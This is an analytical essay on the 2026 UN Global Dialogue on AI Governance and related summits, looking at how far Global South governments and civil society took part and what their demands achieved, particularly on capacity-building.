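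Every UN member state can attend the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as can companies, universities and civil society (non-governmental groups such as charities and rights organisations). Getting to speak is harder. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gave governments a two-hour high-level session on the first day and other groups a similar one-hour session. At three minutes per speech, two hours is enough for 40 speakers, or about a quarter of the delegations that came. Governments and others could also sign up to speak in the thematic sessions, according to a United Nations transcript.

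Two of those sessions, on AI's opportunities and on gaps between countries, took place at the same time, so a ministry that had sent one person had to miss one. A large delegation could cover both and still have people free to talk informally with other governments.

There is no travel budget. The General Assembly only encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to pay for people from developing countries to attend, and asks that their contributions be public. If sending someone to Geneva costs $3,000, sending two people from each of 40 poor countries would cost $240,000, not much more than one round of the Cape Town fellowship. The UN's richer members could easily afford that, but each place depends on a donor choosing to pay for it. A government may also hesitate to criticise a company that bought its official's plane ticket, though publishing the contributions at least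 lets others see the connection.

Visas are a separate problem. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of civil society groups asked the organisers to help participants get visas, especially those from the Global South. They also asked for clear confirmation of speakers' slots and at least two weeks' notice of any changes to panel formats. Late changes are harder on someone in Kathmandu, who may need the confirmation before applying for a visa, than on someone who lives in Geneva.

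### What the Geneva meeting produced

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 80 of these countries must have been among the 118 states that were party to none of the seven earlier initiatives in the UN's 2024 count. By this measure the meeting was far more open than any of those initiatives, although around 30 member states seem not to have attended.

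Other attendance figures vary widely. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, and EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* reports over 4,200 from more than 170 countries. The lower figures may leave out people who registered but didn't attend, or who were in Geneva for two other technology meetings that week.

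The meeting produced no treaty or joint declaration. Its main result is the co-chairs' summary, which governments didn't negotiate line by line. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views coming together:

- AI can help development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity, since access alone isn't enough.
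- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes investment and cooperation.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of building and using AI.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring everyone together.

Hardly any government would object to these points, so they are little help in predicting what any government will do. Participants at the meeting also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plan to connect the many existing initiatives instead of replacing them. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) presents this as a way for smaller coalitions to make progress without waiting for all 193 members, but acknowledges that the plan can't bind the United States or China.

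Costa Rica made one of the more practical suggestions, a basic level of compatibility between countries' AI rules by 2027. Countries would use the same terms, comparable risk levels and similar documents, report incidents in compatible formats, and test systems in several languages. A start-up in San José could then reuse most of its paperwork to sell in Brazil or Kenya. A few countries could start without the great powers, and others could join later.

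Governments will negotiate more directly in 2027. The next co-chairs have to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation, during which the General Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The Assembly has so far scheduled no Dialogue after the second, which is on 3 and 4 May in New York.

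### What the main groups wanted

The United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025. When it called for the vote on the panel, it described both UN bodies as a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. It still sent a White House adviser, who spoke in Geneva about economic growth and the benefits of using AI. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the country's absence, but it seems to have taken part at a low level.

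China has backed the UN process from the start and warned against letting AI governance become "a game of the club of wealthy nations". In February it urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and its ambassador spoke in the Geneva session on gaps between countries. This position matches what many developing countries want, and it also suits China. CSIS points out that rules made at the UN would dilute American influence and that leadership there improves China's image.

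The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks jointly with China, has focused on a fair role for its members. Iraq, speaking for the bloc in September 2025, asked the Dialogue to deal with gaps in AI infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. Uruguay, speaking for it in February 2026, called for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted the American call for a vote. Paraguay and Tunisia belong to the bloc but didn't vote for the panel, so the bloc's statements don't always bind its members.

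Many civil society groups wanted the Dialogue to limit what companies and governments may do. The five coalitions asked the co-chairs to call for bans or suspensions of certain AI systems and uses, such as mass surveillance using faces or fingerprints and AI that makes chemical or biological weapons much easier to build. They also wanted more attention to the environment and to the people who label data and mine minerals.

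The consultations before the meeting confirm this division. Tanner and colleagues report that they received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. It would therefore be a mistake to treat capacity-building as the priority of the South as a whole, since a ministry and a rights group in Dhaka, for example, may well have ranked the two topics in opposite orders.

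### The India summit and the shift away from safety

India hosted the AI Impact Summit, part of the series that began at Bletchley, in New Delhi in February 2026. Officials came from countries with widely differing AI capabilities. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, led the American delegation, and the UN Secretary-General attended. Speakers at sessions that week included digital ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, Kenya's technology envoy and the head of the OECD.

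MAP-AI, a project that supports civil society in AI talks, described the summit's stated focus as democratising AI, inclusion and access. Governments issued a non-binding declaration. Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026), which left little hope of a stronger agreement.

Some people see the move from "safety" to "impact" as a Southern correction to a Northern agenda, and there is good evidence that many Southern officials and groups wanted it. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) covers a session on Africa at which Philip Thigo, the Kenyan envoy, argued that the real existential threats to the continent were to democracy, social harmony and people's control over their own lives. Thigo also objected to AI that makes Africa dependent and to companies that take African data and earn the profits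 elsewhere, but still thought that some scientists should study the danger of AI escaping human control.

*Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) reports similar views from a MAP-AI meeting in the same week. For many participants from the South, safety meant preventing harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. Some worried that too much attention to the most advanced systems would hide these harms. MAP-AI invites people who work on rights and participation, so its meetings probably include more critics of the narrow definition of safety than a random group of Southern experts would.

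However, India didn't start the shift. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, points out that the 2025 summit in Paris had already replaced "safety" with "action", and that many people there found it more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Britain and the United States also renamed their safety institutes. The new emphasis suited the Trump administration and companies that wanted to sell AI. "Impact" reflected the wishes of many Southern governments, but it probably succeeded because powerful Northern ones had lost interest in "safety" too.

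Some Southern critics didn't welcome the focus on access either. Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, object to the assumption that more AI is always good for poor countries. A government that gets cheap access to a chatbot for its clinics gains little if nobody has tested the chatbot and it gives bad advice in the local language.

Severe risks were still on the programme in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) covers a session on the most advanced systems, held an hour before the one on Africa. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, called for a slowdown in the race towards superintelligence. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister, compared AI rules to the safe distance between aircraft, which regulators set only after long testing. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's minister, warned that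 standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. AI Safety Connect, an outside organisation founded to promote this subject, arranged the session, so it shows that ministers were willing to discuss severe risks, but not that the summit prioritised those risks.

Speakers in both sessions raised problems with how AI incidents are recorded. Mathias Cormann of the OECD wanted companies and governments to report them in a common format. In the session on Africa, Chinasa Okolo, who now also works for the UN's digital office, complained that incident databases contain so little about the continent that a search for "Africa" brings up results on African Americans. A shared reporting system that accepted cases in African languages would help with both problems.

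Governments still test advanced models together through the network of AI safety institutes, but India and every African country except Kenya were outside it in July 2026. If summits give safety less time and discussions of severe risk move to groups like this network, Southern governments will have gained more influence over the summit agenda just as an important part of the subject moved to groups that many of them do not belong to.

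### Help for civil society

Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance (MAP-AI) is one attempt to bring more people into these talks. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and rights groups, launched it in 2025 with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The project holds meetings, sends joint submissions to the UN, and pays for some people to attend.

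In *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*, Santosh Sidgel (2026), who runs the Kathmandu non-profit Digital Rights Nepal, found the Geneva meeting useful and noticed many participants from the Global Majority. But Sidgel wrote that the meeting gave less attention to countries and communities with little say over how AI develops, and that there was little discussion of Indigenous people, sexual minorities, disabled people or the environment. Sidgel advised Southern governments to agree on common positions before the New York meeting, because 50 countries are harder to ignore when they ask for the same thing.

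MAP-AI's meetings before the Dialogue drew more than 500 participants, in person and online, and about 120 speakers, according to Sequera Buzarquis in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*. Sequera Buzarquis belongs to TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group that contributed to the UN consultation. Paraguay's government voted against the scientific panel in the same UN process. For such groups, an international project may offer a better way into the talks than their foreign ministry does.

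Attending a summit does not guarantee a place in its negotiations. Sequera Buzarquis reports that governments shut civil society out of the negotiations at both the Paris and New Delhi summits. In Geneva, MAP-AI and its partners held a separate day of meetings after the Dialogue. According to Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch*, 180 people attended, including 19 (11%) from governments and 70 (39%) from civil society. Participants could talk directly to the Dialogue's two co-chairs, who would write its summary, but most governments were absent.

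Sequera Buzarquis suggests holding regional meetings before each Dialogue, giving them real power over its agenda, and letting communities testify in their own languages. Aneja and Gupta also want regional meetings, which would be permanent and have their own funding. Such meetings could be more useful than paying for more people to fly to New York. A meeting in Asunción or Kathmandu could include people who would never get an American visa, and still send its two or three main demands to the co-chairs.

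### Png's paradox of participation

Marie-Therese Png, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, had described the general problem before any of these meetings took place. In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) borrows the phrase "paradox of participation" from earlier writers for cases where excluded groups get seats but the structures that harm them stay the same. Organisers may publicise the number of countries that attended while the same people still control the money, set the agenda and make the decisions.

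For example, a forum on AI could raise the number of African delegations from five to 50. If the countries that host the big AI companies still set the agenda, the new delegations could comment on rules for chatbots but might never get to discuss the wages of people who label data in Nairobi.

The harms that concern Png include dependence on foreign computing infrastructure, poor working conditions in the supply chain, and companies testing new systems on people in poorer countries. Png wants Southern participants to challenge unfair procedures, explain local risks and propose other forms of governance, not just fill places in a process that someone else designed.

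Seats sometimes do matter. Png cites political scientists who argue that Southern states have shaped many international norms and got little credit for it. Costa Rica helped lead the negotiations that created the UN panel and the Dialogue, and El Salvador's ambassador helped choose the topics for Geneva and write the summary. Png says inclusion usually doesn't change who controls the agenda, but both of these countries had some control over it.

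Cai and Guan (2026) argue in *The Differentiated Global South* that it is easy to add developing countries to a list of signatories, and that real inclusion means enabling them to test models, regulate purchases, build datasets and use computing power. They work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and their emphasis is close to the Chinese government's. A risk of their approach is that a country that gets its computers, models and training from a single foreign power may find it harder to disagree with that power in the next round of talks. They partly recognise this risk by recommending contracts that don't lock countries in.

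### Following one demand into the final text

One way to test Png's idea is to trace a Southern demand through the documents. The demand for help with AI capacity suits this test because Southern governments have made it repeatedly and in similar words.

| Date | What happened to the demand | Money |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI capacity-building that China had proposed | |
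| August 2025 | The rules for the Dialogue made capacity gaps one of its seven themes, including skills and powerful computers | Voluntary contributions, and UN agencies' existing resources |
| September 2025 | Iraq, for the Group of 77, asked for meaningful steps on infrastructure, capacity and skills | |
| First half of 2026 | Governments ranked capacity-building first in the consultations | |
| July 2026 | Two of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence were largely about capacity | "Sustained investment" is essential, with no amount, payer or deadline |

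The demand got into the final text. The wording became stronger in one respect, because the co-chairs distinguished between access to AI and the capacity to build and govern it. The scientific panel's report draws a similar distinction, so the panel's evidence may have helped.

The Geneva talks did not produce funding. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, asked there for commitments "backed by financing & measurable progress", according to its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The four areas of convergence in the summary include neither a sum nor a way to measure progress. The summary has some value because a minister in Lusaka can quote it when asking a donor for a computing centre, but it does not oblige any donor to agree.

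This fits Png's paradox quite well. Southern countries had seats, a co-chair and their main demand in the text, while the distribution of computing power stayed the same. But by December 2026 the summary was only a few months old, which was too little time to build many data centres. Almost any meeting would also confirm the paradox if all remaining inequality counts as evidence for it. A fairer test would set a standard in advance, such as whether the common understandings of 2027 include a fund with a stated size, named contributors and a role for recipients in running it. If they do, participation will have changed something that Png expects to stay the same.

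Demands that would restrict governments and companies seem to have had less success. The five civil society coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, asked the co-chairs to name AI uses that should be banned and to make caution the default in building and using AI. Neither request appears among the four areas of convergence. The co-chairs were looking for points most participants shared, and a ban on mass surveillance would have met resistance from governments that practise it, in both the South and the North.

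The Tech Global Institute, a policy group that works on the Global Majority, had asked for more modest changes. CADE's *Civil society submission urges UN AI dialogue to prioritise Global Majority governance* lists regional AI audit units, language interpretation, money for grassroots groups to attend, and a system for tracking whether governments keep their promises. The four areas don't specifically mention any of these, though an audit unit could count as the institutional capacity they call for. The tracking system would be the cheapest of these requests to set up. One official could publish a yearly table of each promise, who made it and what they had done since, and the governments that had asked for capacity-building could then see who had paid for any.
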